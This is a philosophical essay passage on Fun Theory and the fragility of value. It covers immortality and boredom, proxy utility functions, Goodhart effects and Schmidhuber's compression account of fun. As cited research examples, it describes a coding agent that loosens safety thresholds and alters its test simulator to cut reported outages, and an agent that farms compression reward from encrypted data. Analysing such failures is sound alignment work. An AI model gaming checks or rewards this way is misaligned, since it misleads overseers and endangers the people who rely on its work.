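Williams thinks new desires don't solve the problem because someone with entirely different projects and attitudes would not be her, or at least not in the way that matters to her now. Pereira and Timmerman illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In it, you are twenty and have five years to live. A treatment would give you about sixty happy years, but you would hate the sports you now like, love the music you now despise and lose touch with your closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

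Several philosophers argue that some categorical desires never run out. John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin point out that someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, because people keep writing more. Neil Levy suggests the pursuit of truth and the pursuit of justice as examples. J. J. Wisnewski imagines a musician who masters every instrument and then starts inventing new ones.

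Shelly Kagan argues, however, that a desire can go stale without being satisfied. He says that after you had seen billions of great works of art, there would still be paintings you hadn't seen, but none could engage you afresh. Pereira and Timmerman consider a strict version of this idea, on which satisfying a desire has no value after a certain number of times. They find it ad hoc and point out that it seems absurd when applied to close friendships.

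Diminishing value alone wouldn't be enough to support Williams's argument. If the first novel is worth 10 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, all the novels together can never be worth more than 20. But if the second is worth 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on, the total grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 novels to reach 100.

Fischer's best reply is that some pleasures are repeatable. A mathematical problem may be worth solving only once, but people happily return to a favourite song if they don't play it on a loop. The blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) sums up his view as requiring the right distribution of pleasures over time. Activities A and B illustrate the difference between him and Williams. If switching restores an activity's full value, as in the earlier example, alternating them stays rewarding for ever. If every repeat halves the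 value permanently, an endless life of A and B can never total more than 20 + 18 = 38, which an agent whose activities recover their full value reaches in four turns.

People's experience seems to support both of them. Songs do recover, but perhaps not completely, and nobody has tested one over ten thousand years.

Christopher Belshaw suggests that forgetting would help. Seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring partly because you remember the other nineteen. A reader of *Complex Novelty* would go further, deliberately deleting some memories and reliving the twenty-first century in a simulation. Roy Perrett finds the prospect of endless forgetting "nauseating", because it would rule out lasting progress. Yudkowsky would presumably agree with Perrett. If fun is a matter of learning, a mind that forever relearns the same things makes no progress, even though each lesson is new to it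 at the time.

Other critics accept that a person's desires run out but deny that this leaves her with no reason to go on. Thaddeus Metz imagines that Mother Teresa was bored every minute she spent with the poor. Her life would still have had meaning because she helped so many people. So boredom needn't make a life pointless, but the example is less reassuring if nobody in the future needs help.

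Sophie-Grace Chappell replies that projects overlap like the threads in a rope, so a person can change completely over a thousand years without any sudden break. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, and that slowly turning into a political extremist isn't obviously better than doing it overnight. David Benatar's objection, which is harder to answer, is that a five-year-old has almost none of the projects she will have at forty, and might find them baffling, but surely has a reason to grow up. If such a change doesn't remove her reason, it is hard to see why a similar change later must remove an adult's reason to keep living.

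Williams has therefore not shown that an endless life would be bad for everyone. He may be right about some people, such as those with few interests whose tastes don't recover. According to Tsuruta's *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, most philosophers who have discussed the subject since Williams have argued that an immortal life would not be a human life. Tsuruta rejects their arguments and concludes that an immortal life could still be desirable.

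### Larger minds and more to learn

Williams assumed that people's minds would stay roughly the same size. Yudkowsky doesn't, which at first seems to make the problem worse, because a smarter mind learns faster and so should run out of fun sooner. For example, a chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human.

Yudkowsky says fun lies between problems too easy to be interesting and problems too hard to learn from. As a mind grows, some problems become trivial, while others that used to be impossible become merely very difficult. A chimpanzee, for example, can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. Yudkowsky thinks humans can have far more kinds of fun than chimpanzees can, and that this gap is much larger than the difference in brain size would suggest.

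He calls the range of worthwhile problems open to a mind its Fun Space. The number of problems that a mind of size N can represent grows like 2^N. He argues that even if Fun Space grows only like N², it will contain more than anyone could get through before wanting to move on to a larger mind. The sad part would be leaving each size of mind with most of its Fun Space unexplored.

This doesn't quite follow, because the rate at which a mind uses up fun also matters. With N² growth, a mind that doubles in size has four times as much to explore, but if it also learns eight times as fast, it will finish in half the time. Yudkowsky's argument requires new problems to appear faster than growing minds can exhaust them. The comparison with chimpanzees makes that plausible for the step from them to us, but we have no examples of minds further up.

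He looks for further support in mathematics. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer, and the Busy Beaver number for N is the most steps that any such machine with N states can take before stopping, starting from a blank tape. The numbers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2008 mathematicians believed the fifth was 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can calculate all these numbers. If one could, we could find out whether any given machine ever stops by running it for the Busy Beaver number of steps. Alan Turing proved that no general method for this exists.

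Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an endless series of insights that don't reduce to earlier ones. He calls the argument suggestive, not conclusive, and admits that someone might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines. One reader described a much simpler way to get endless variety, which is to think about the number 1 for a year, then 2, then 3. Nobody would call that endless fun. Although mathematics can guarantee that there will always be something new to know, the new thing may not be worth knowing.

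Yudkowsky expects some people to say that they no longer find insights as deep as those of their childhood. He is confident that he has found more such insights since his own childhood than they believe exist. But they may be right about depth. Small children learn that objects still exist when out of sight and that other people have minds, and an adult can learn a great deal without learning anything else so basic.

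### How much room a growing mind needs

Even an unlimited supply of insights would be useless to a mind that ran out of matter to think with. *Continuous Improvement* (2009) asks how long a life could keep getting better. The answer depends largely on whether people need to gain a fixed amount each year or a fixed percentage. Yudkowsky suspects they need a percentage, partly because human senses detect proportional differences. Someone carrying one kilogram notices an extra hundred grams, but someone carrying twenty may not.

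Suppose that fun grows as the cube of brain size and that people demand 2 per cent more fun every year. Brain size must then grow tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so a brain that started as a single atom would use all of them after 80 tenfold increases, or about 28,000 years. A human brain already contains roughly 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 increases, or about 19,000 years.

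Robin Hanson had remarked that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom, so perhaps a mind could have vastly more fun without using more material. Yudkowsky considers a memory card listing the longest-running Turing machines for every size up to 10,000 states, and can understand a mathematician who thinks it worth more than the rest of the universe. But nobody could appreciate its contents without unlimited computing power, and one reader thought this made the card almost worthless.

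The outlook is much better if people are content to add a fixed amount each year. In many versions of cosmology, minds could then grow steadily until the end of the universe and have children too. A reader suggested that even steady growth was more than necessary, because a life with large enough ups and downs would never feel flat to someone with a poor memory. Alicorn's objection to continuous improvement also helps, since someone who needs new things to do, but doesn't need each year to be better than the last, may manage with a fairly modest brain.

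Growing minds also face Williams's worry about identity. Yudkowsky can't imagine a version of himself the size of a galaxy, so it is unclear why he should want to become one. He answers that he only wants to live one more day, and expects to want the same tomorrow. Each later self could see a little further ahead and would have its own reasons to continue. Like Chappell's rope, this answer doesn't require him to have a reason today for wanting a life in the distant future.

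### Feeling bored and being uninteresting

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom from the question of whether a life is objectively interesting. A civilisation with advanced control over the brain might abolish the feeling quite easily, but its citizens could still lead uninteresting lives. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, finds table legs fascinating, yet it is hard to read about the 162,329 he has made without thinking that something has gone wrong.

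The distinction affects how we should read the example of A and B. If repeated A is worth less only because it feels worse, then a drug that kept A feeling fresh would raise AAAA from 18.75 to 40, and the agent should take the drug and ignore B. If repetition itself makes the sequence worse, the drug would change how AAAA felt but leave its score at 18.75.

"Objectively" need not mean independently of all minds. Someone who reads "fun" rigidly can call Peer's life uninteresting by our present standard, however he has changed his own. It is also unclear how much interestingness should count. A life of war and exile may be far more interesting to read about than one in a pleasant village, but few people would choose it for their children. Yudkowsky's standard partly avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the person living the life is learning, not on what an audience would enjoy.

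Hanson doubted that most people share that standard. In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, he asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human idea of boredom or just his own. He suggested that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money and status. They may want a new car every year, but for status rather than to learn something from it.

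Yudkowsky replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance, since such people don't eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. Another commenter thought they would find a truly static life unbearable, but suggested that people may value novelty more in the abstract than from day to day.

A third commenter contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the latest *Final Fantasy*. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that *Mario Kart* players keep noticing new details, and that playing against friends makes the game far more complicated. One of them rewatched *King Kong* for the same reason. This drew the fair complaint that "novelty" loses its ordinary meaning if it includes watching the same film again. If a defender can always find some tiny lesson in a repeated activity, the theory no longer rules anything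 out, including Peer's table legs.

It seems safer to admit that people differ in how much novelty they need. The *Mario Kart* commenter then raised a question of fairness, since people who always need more complicated fun will use far more resources than those who don't. The commenter proposed dividing everything equally and letting the contented players enjoy their half for longer. On Yudkowsky's figures, if the others' minds must grow tenfold every 350 years, giving up half the universe would shorten their lives by only about 105 years.

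## What happens when a utility function leaves part of fun out

People who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times could probably be happy in a future with less novelty than Yudkowsky would like. *Value is Fragile* is about a more drastic loss, in which an agent that controls the future has goals that leave out one part of human value entirely.

Yudkowsky never sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to go roughly like this:

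1. Human value has many parts.
2. Several of these parts are critical, meaning that the loss of just that one would remove nearly all the worth of the future.
3. Valuable things appear because an agent that values them works to produce them.
4. An agent whose goals lack a part has no reason to produce it, and no reason to want the missing goal back.
5. So if an agent controls the future and its goals lack even one critical part, the future will be nearly worthless.

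Yudkowsky adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value", though more than one possible blow would. He calls a world without laughter sad, but such a world could presumably still have some value.

Valuable things can appear without anybody valuing them first. Nobody planned the sunset, and evolution produced creatures who love music without itself valuing anything. Yudkowsky's claim that valuable things appear only because somebody values them is therefore too strong, as he recognizes when he writes of evolution's "morally miraculous stupidity". The claim is more plausible for a future in which one agent uses all the available matter for its own ends, which leaves little room for happy accidents. Even then, a part of fun missing from the agent's utility function might arise as a by-product, since an agent that wants real discoveries has to do some new things.

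The argument depends mostly on the claim that losing one part of value can ruin nearly all the rest. Yudkowsky supports it with three examples: the replaying mind, the mind that becomes its own experience machine and the nonsentient optimizer. The examples are vivid, but they don't explain why one loss would do so much damage, which depends on how the parts of value combine.

### Dividing twelve units

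Suppose an agent has twelve units of resources to divide among pleasure (p), novelty (n) and contact with reality (r). Suppose the true value of a split is √p + √n + √r, so each extra unit of anything adds less than the one before. The best split is (4, 4, 4), which is worth 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An agent whose utility function omits novelty will choose (6, 0, 6), which is worth about 4.9.

Now suppose the true value is the product p × n × r. The best split is still (4, 4, 4), and the agent without novelty still chooses (6, 0, 6).

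| True value | Best split (4, 4, 4) | Split without novelty (6, 0, 6) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p + √n + √r | 6 | 4.9 | 82% |
| p × n × r | 64 | 0 | 0% |

The agent makes the same mistake and does the same thing in both rows, but it loses less than a fifth of the value in one and all of it in the other. So human value isn't fragile just because it has many parts. If the parts simply add up, each omission matters less the more parts there are, and a list as long as Fun Theory's would be rather reassuring. With twenty parts of this kind, an agent that omitted one would still get 97 per cent of the best result.

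### Which parts of fun multiply

Consciousness is the clearest case of a part that multiplies the others, since even the nonsentient optimizer's discoveries contain no fun without it.

Contact with reality, by contrast, doesn't seem to multiply the value of everything else, at least for some people. If it did, life in the experience machine would be worth nothing to them, however much pleasure it offered, but 42 per cent of participants in one of Weijers's surveys accepted the machine. Those who refused needn't treat contact with reality as a multiplier either, because they may just add it to the other values with a large weight.

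The loss is harder to judge when a utility function leaves out novelty. The replaying mind's best experience is still good by human standards the first time, so the total value isn't zero. If each repeat is worth half the one before, the total soon levels off at almost nothing compared with what the same resources could have produced over billions of years. But if every repeat is worth 5 and something new would have been worth 90, the mind keeps about 6 per cent of the value. The size of the loss therefore depends on how quickly repetition lowers an experience's value, and people disagree about that.

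Yudkowsky's qualification suggests a mixed formula. Let h stand for humour, and let c be 1 if anyone is conscious and 0 if nobody is:

Value = c × (√p + √n + √r + √h)

An agent that omits humour keeps 87 per cent of the best result, while one that omits consciousness may lose everything. To support his conclusion, Yudkowsky needs more than one part of fun whose omission would lose everything, or nearly everything. The case looks strong only for consciousness.

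### A theorem about missing attributes

A sum is less safe than the twelve-unit example suggests. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about several attributes of the world and has to rely on a robot to change it. The human's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls. The human can't list every attribute, so the robot is given a proxy, a measure that includes only some of them. The robot then keeps increasing the proxy's value.

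They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

The paper's main theorem describes how much harm optimising an incomplete proxy can do. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring the human down to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true however the robot optimises the proxy. Without the condition, the guarantee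 fails for some proxies.

The attributes can be added instead of multiplied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a sum satisfies the theorem's condition if the return on every attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and each unit of it uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The result depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. In the twelve-unit example, novelty couldn't go below zero, but pleasure can, because its opposite is suffering.

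For example, suppose each part of fun contributes 1 − 2^(−x), where x is its amount. Four units contribute 0.94, no units contribute 0, and minus four units contribute −15. Suppose also that the agent's utility function omits pleasure, and that making people miserable, perhaps by overworking them, frees resources for other things.

| Lowest possible pleasure | Agent's split (p, n, r) | True value |
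|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 6, 6) | 1.97 |
| −4 | (−4, 8, 8) | −13 |
| −10 | (−10, 11, 11) | −1,021 |

The best split, (4, 4, 4), is worth 2.81. Novelty and contact with reality can each contribute at most 1, but the harm from suffering has no limit. A function that omits pleasure is therefore much more dangerous than one that omits humour, because the amount of humour in a future can't fall below zero.

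Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a website that recommends content to illustrate the problem. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5.

Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement might first reach the ideal, a total of 20, and then continue to about 7.1 for each of those two and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. Anyone who checked early would have seen utility rise and concluded that the proxy was working.

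### How to repair an incomplete goal

One remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Any improvement in a well-chosen proxy is then a real improvement, because nothing else has changed. This is difficult because the robot has to protect many things that nobody has told it about.

Another approach is to let the human revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't work if the robot is so wasteful that it might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain elsewhere. The safest policy then would be to switch it off at once. But revision helps if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. The human lists the attributes that would currently gain most from an extra unit of resources, and updates the list as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell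 prove that utility then keeps rising for a while, though it may stop short of the maximum.

If people can use both methods, they can reach the best possible state. In the additive version of the twelve-unit example, suppose the world starts at (10, 1, 1), which is worth 5.16. The human asks the robot to find the best balance between pleasure and novelty and leave reality unchanged. This gives (5.5, 5.5, 1), worth 5.69. The human then asks for the best balance between pleasure and reality, which gives (3.25, 5.5, 3.25), worth 5.95. Further rounds approach (4, 4, 4), even though no single instruction balances more than two parts of fun.

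Somebody still has to know which part is most neglected in each round. The method suits people who can't write down all their values at once, but it is less useful if they have never noticed that novelty matters to them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A proxy can be wrong even if it leaves nothing out. Neth (2026) objected to the model because a proxy might include every attribute in a simplified form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection and gives conditions under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

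Their simplest model has a finite number of possible worlds, each with a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent and the humans disagree about at most a certain fraction of the worlds. If humans rate no world as perfect, any limit that permits even one disagreement also permits a catastrophic agent.

Suppose an agent controls the switches at a railway junction with two trains and four possible settings. Humans rate three settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth makes the trains crash, and humans rate it 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1 will cause the crash if it has enough power.

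An agent can safely make more errors if humans regard more worlds as perfect. Suppose humans give the top score to 5 futures out of 100. Disaster is certain only if the agent underrates all five and also overrates a terrible one, which can't happen if it misjudges fewer than 6 per cent of the futures. Yudkowsky's cheerful picture of a galaxy full of incomprehensible traders suggests that he thinks there are many excellent futures rather than only one.

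These results show that a catastrophic function can pass the test, but not that a typical function that passes is catastrophic. An agent that rated the third railway setting 0.3 instead of 0.4 would do no harm.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about typical cases. They calculate how much information about human preferences a designer must supply before a highly capable agent's goal is safe:

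Bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × information factor

Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about a particular outcome. The information factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify enough good outcomes that the agent can reach at least one of them.

The amount of information required depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an unrelated goal yields about 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one in a million chance of being attainable. By the formula, the designer must then supply about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues reach impossibly large quantities because they suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

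Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so learning that a weekend with friends was good would tell an agent nothing about the next weekend with the same friends. They relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but still treat the groups as independent of each other. They acknowledge this limitation, which is serious in the case of fun because people routinely judge unfamiliar pleasures by their similarity to familiar ones.

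Other work suggests that strong optimisation of a slightly wrong goal need not end badly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They treat an option's score as its true value plus an error. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, and true values vary more, choosing options with ever higher scores still yields ever higher true value on average. For example, if true values have a variance of 4, errors have a variance of 1, and the two are independent, options scoring above some very high level have an average true value of about 80 per cent of that level.

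If errors instead have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come mainly from errors. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, stronger optimisation drives the true value towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which optimisation stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

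A utility function can be wrong and still lead to a good outcome. This is less reassuring when the function omits novelty, because the resulting error is systematic rather than random. Whenever novelty competes for resources with something the function includes, the agent raises its score by taking resources away from novelty.

### Missing terms, wrong weights and wrong targets

A function can also include novelty but give it too little weight. If the twelve-unit agent adds up square roots but counts novelty at half its weight, it chooses roughly (5.3, 1.3, 5.3) and keeps 96 per cent of the value. If it multiplies the parts but uses √n instead of n, it chooses (4.8, 2.4, 4.8) and keeps 86 per cent. Even when the parts multiply, halving novelty's weight does much less damage than setting it to zero.

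This depends on the function having roughly the right shape. Suppose it ignores diminishing returns and counts units, with a weight of 1 for pleasure and 0.99 for each of the other parts of fun. The agent puts all twelve units into pleasure. Although the weights are almost perfect, the agent keeps only 58 per cent of the value if the true function adds the parts, and none if it multiplies them.

A utility function can do just as badly by giving weight to something that deserves none. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can earn a large reward by reaching its real goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward is 100 and the agent can earn it once every 50 turns, for an average of 2 per turn. If its utility function also gives 5 per turn for staying in a state on the way to the goal, it will stay there for ever. Similarly,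 someone who slightly valued saving for a holiday for its own sake could end up never going.

A term can also refer to the wrong thing. A function might include "contact with reality" but measure whether people feel in contact with it. If that feeling is easy to produce, the agent devotes almost no resources to real contact, and the result is much the same as if the function had omitted it. This error is harder to find than an omission because "contact with reality" still appears in the list of terms.

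Marklund and colleagues give a practical example in which a utility company tells a coding agent to reduce power cuts. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator that tests its code. The number of cuts falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

### Extreme optimisation, and whether humans are fragile to each other

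The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. He cites Katja Grace's observation that removing boredom or consciousness is a very specific way of being "slightly different". Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that if someone had an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly.

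The best general argument Carlsmith finds is "extremal Goodhart". A slightly wrong utility function and the right one may rank most familiar options alike, but a very powerful agent searches a much larger range of options, where the rankings may diverge. The option that scores highest on the wrong function might then be no better, by the right function, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is probably worth very little. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the rankings diverge. Research on heavy tails is one attempt to do that.

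This discussion combines three separate claims. The first is that slightly different values lead to very different ideal futures. The second is that people who start with different values would still disagree after careful reflection. The third is that some agent will push the future to an extreme. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. The first claim also has exceptions, since an agent that wants only one perfect pearl leaves room for nearly everything else.

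Extremal Goodhart isn't specific to machines, and Carlsmith asks what it implies about other people. Some of his friends would be content with repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. If leaving out boredom destroys nearly all value, a future run by these friends would be about as bad, from Yudkowsky's point of view, as one run by a paperclip maximizer. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They agree about many ordinary decisions, but the first group's perfect universe is full of bliss and the second's is empty.

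One reply is that people would mostly agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But without that hypothesis, or some other limit on the argument, you would have reason not to trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself once a book or a love affair had changed you a little.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would do far better than paperclips, and takes the conclusion's absurdity as a reason to question its assumptions. A reader of his essay made the related point that every new person has somewhat different values, yet few of us would expect to be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. That seems right, but the argument from fragility is about agents who gain the power to rearrange everything, which new people don't usually do.

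### Mild optimisation, shared power and learned values

If extreme search causes the trouble, an agent could search less hard. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the best one.

There are 91 ways to divide twelve whole units among three uses. Suppose the true value is the product and the agent's function omits novelty. A maximiser gets 0. An agent that picks at random from the top nine splits gets 12.9 on average, and one that picks from the top eighteen gets 21.9. But picking blindly from all 91 gives 22, so here mild optimisation limits the damage without doing any good. (The example flatters blind choice, because every unit goes to something valuable. Most random uses of a galaxy would produce no fun at all.)

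Restraint can do better than this with a more suitable proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, pursued with the right amount of pressure, does better than acting without information, as long as some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The law guarantees that such a proxy exists, but the designer still has to find it. Restraint also means giving up some of the good that a more powerful search could have achieved.

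Sharing power may be more promising. Suppose one agent controls six of the twelve units and omits novelty, so it chooses (3, 0, 3). Another agent, which controls the other six and cares about all three parts, can choose (1, 4, 1). This brings the total back to (4, 4, 4), so the omission does no harm. But this works only if fun depends on the totals, and novelty in one place may do nothing for someone replaying the same experience in another.

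The other agent's goals also matter. If it turns its six units into paperclips, the best that remains is (2, 2, 2), which is worth 71 per cent of the ideal if the parts add and 12.5 per cent if they multiply. Carlsmith thinks people get along partly because nobody can impose a perfect world on everyone else, but he doesn't think having many powerful agents is enough. They might all be maximising staples and thumbtacks, so somebody who cares about good things needs enough power to protect them.

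The remaining reply is that nobody has to write the function down in advance, because an agent could keep learning what people want by watching them, asking when it is unsure and accepting corrections, as Marklund and colleagues recommend. This would help with parts of fun that people recognise when they see them but would forget to put on a list.

However, Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out an irrational agent's preferences just by watching its behaviour. Someone who plays the slot machines every night may love them or may long to stop. Asking would often settle which, as long as the person can still tell the difference and object. In a future of endless replays, people who still got bored would complain, but an agent could also stop the complaints by removing their boredom.

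## Attempts to define fun by a formula

An agent that learned what people enjoy by watching and asking them wouldn't need a definition of fun, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes one in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He recalls learning to juggle three balls in front of a mirror as an adult, and noticing an idiotic grin on his face whenever he made progress. His daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up by herself. Schmidhuber explains both grins by saying that people enjoy discovering regularities they didn't know about, and he thinks the enjoyment can be measured in bits.

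To compress data is to find a shorter description from which someone could recover them exactly. Newton's law of gravity does this for records of falling apples, because anyone who has the law needs to store much less about each apple. Schmidhuber defines two quantities for data D and an observer O at time t:

Beauty: B(D, O(t)) = −(the number of bits O needs at time t to encode D)

Interestingness: I(D, O(t)) = the rate at which B is rising at time t

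He writes that beauty is proportional to the number of bits, but his examples of short proofs and symmetrical faces show that he means the reverse. *Interestingness Is the Derivative of Beauty* (2026), a blog post about the theory, includes the minus sign explicitly.

Since an agent learns in steps, its reward at each step is the number of bits it has just saved:

Reward = bits the old model needs − bits the new model needs

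Both models have to encode everything the agent has seen so far. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber gives this reward several names, including "fun".

Suppose an observer has two records of 1,000 bits each. One repeats a 10-bit pattern 100 times, and the other lists the results of coin tosses. Storing the pattern takes 10 bits, and the instruction to repeat it takes, say, another 30.

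| Record | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern, when the observer notices it | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Repeating pattern, on a second look | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The patterned record is still beautiful on the second look but no longer interesting, while the coin tosses were never beautiful or interesting. Similarly, an agent gets no reward for sitting in a dark room, where it can soon predict everything, or for watching static, which it can never predict.

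### The observer in the formula

Schmidhuber says that any objective theory of good art must take the observer as a parameter. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schönberg more than people who haven't, because they can find the regularities in his music. Someone who has just heard a song ten times in a row has nothing left to learn from it, though another listener may still enjoy it.

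As with Fred and the monster, the observer matters, but it contributes less here. Fred and the monster want different things, while Schmidhuber's observers all want to save bits and differ only in what they have seen and how they learn. Two observers with the same past and the same way of learning must therefore find the same things fun. Schaul, Pape and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, divided compression progress into a part that depends on the data and a part that depends on the learner, neither of which is a taste.

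The formula therefore leaves out a lot of what people enjoy. Schmidhuber deliberately excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because he counts these as external rewards. His agents can have external rewards too, and he suggests simply adding them to the rewards defined by the formula.

The formula doesn't include consciousness either. By definition, any program that saves bits is having fun. Schmidhuber might reply that a good compressor would be conscious, since he thinks it would form an internal symbol for itself, and he is willing to call it conscious whenever that symbol is active. Anyone who finds this standard for consciousness too weak will say that Yudkowsky's nonsentient optimizer could have an enormous amount of fun according to the formula.

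### Encrypted data and the key

Schmidhuber presented his theory in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. A live report for The New Atlantis called his claim thought-provoking but "a great example of metaphor gone awry". According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to get better at compressing its sensory data, because this would lead it to do science and create art.

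Yudkowsky agreed that science compresses data, but said in the questions afterwards that the AI could compress data far better by building a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros. The device would show the AI the encrypted stream and then reveal the key.

A good cipher makes a string of a thousand ones look like a thousand coin tosses, so the agent needs 1,000 bits to store the result. Suppose the agent already knows the cipher and the key is 128 bits long. Once it has the key, it needs only 128 bits for the key and about 30 for the description "a thousand ones", so it earns a reward of about 842, the number of bits saved. With a million ones, the same key would earn it nearly a million. The device then picks a new key and starts again. It could supply several breakthroughs a second this way, whereas a physicist may work for years to find one law.

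One of Schmidhuber's own examples suggests that the agent would not get bored with this. He imagines a world in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. The agent soon learns to open the next red box, and it keeps opening them because each one teaches it something. The encryption device similarly provides an endless supply of new patterns that are easy to learn.

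Yudkowsky generalised the point in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), arguing that people who propose a single grand value for an AI think only of attractive ways to satisfy it. A longer version of this conference paper is titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

Schmidhuber's papers contain the beginnings of a defence. He says that the real goal of many agents is to solve problems set from outside, and that curiosity helps because, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past helps to predict the future. Newton's law helps in this way, but the key to one scrambled stream doesn't help to predict the next. This is a good reason to build curiosity into an agent that has other work to do. The defence is weaker if compression is supposed to be the agent's only goal, because such an agent has an incentive to make its world less realistic.

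Moshe Looks's short paper *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, which thanks Schmidhuber for discussion, offers a more technical defence. Looks credits Steve Rayhawk with a version of the objection in which a program expands a random seed of n bits into 2^n bits that look random. A 40-bit seed produces a sequence of about a trillion bits. An agent that stores the whole sequence and then learns the seed can free nearly all of that storage.

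Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on the agent's penalty for computing time. If there is no penalty, the agent can use a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces the beginning of the sequence. The agent then already has a short description, so learning the seed saves nothing. Schmidhuber also suggests a measure that adds one bit each time the running time doubles. On that measure, learning a 40-bit seed saves only about log₂ 40, or roughly 5 bits.

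However, Looks accepts that this doesn't rescue the principle, because Schmidhuber intended it for agents that are too limited to run such searches. Looks suggests weighting the data instead, so that agents get credit for progress on books or human faces but none for progress on pseudorandom sequences. He calls the result less elegant but perhaps more practical. It is also a different kind of theory, because someone has to choose the weights, and a full set would be much like the long list of human interests that the formula was meant to replace.

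Looks's second complaint is about timing. A consistent agent discounts a reward by the same proportion for each unit of delay, but people seem to discount hyperbolically, so that a reward r after a delay t is worth about r/(1 + t). Suppose someone can have 5 units of fun now or 9 after a delay of three units. The 9 is worth 9/4 = 2.25, so they take the 5. Ten units earlier, they would have valued the two at 5/11 = 0.45 and 9/14 = 0.64 and preferred to wait. Looks infers that people do best with experiences that stop them from using up the pleasure too quickly. This seems right about detective novels. A novel that named the murderer on the first page would save the reader the same number of bits but wouldn't be nearly as much fun.

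### A television in a maze

In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious agents in proportion to their prediction errors, assuming that a large error would lead to learning. A year later he pointed out that such an agent could get stuck watching noise, which it can never learn to predict. He therefore began rewarding improvement in prediction instead. Other researchers kept using prediction error, which is easier to calculate.

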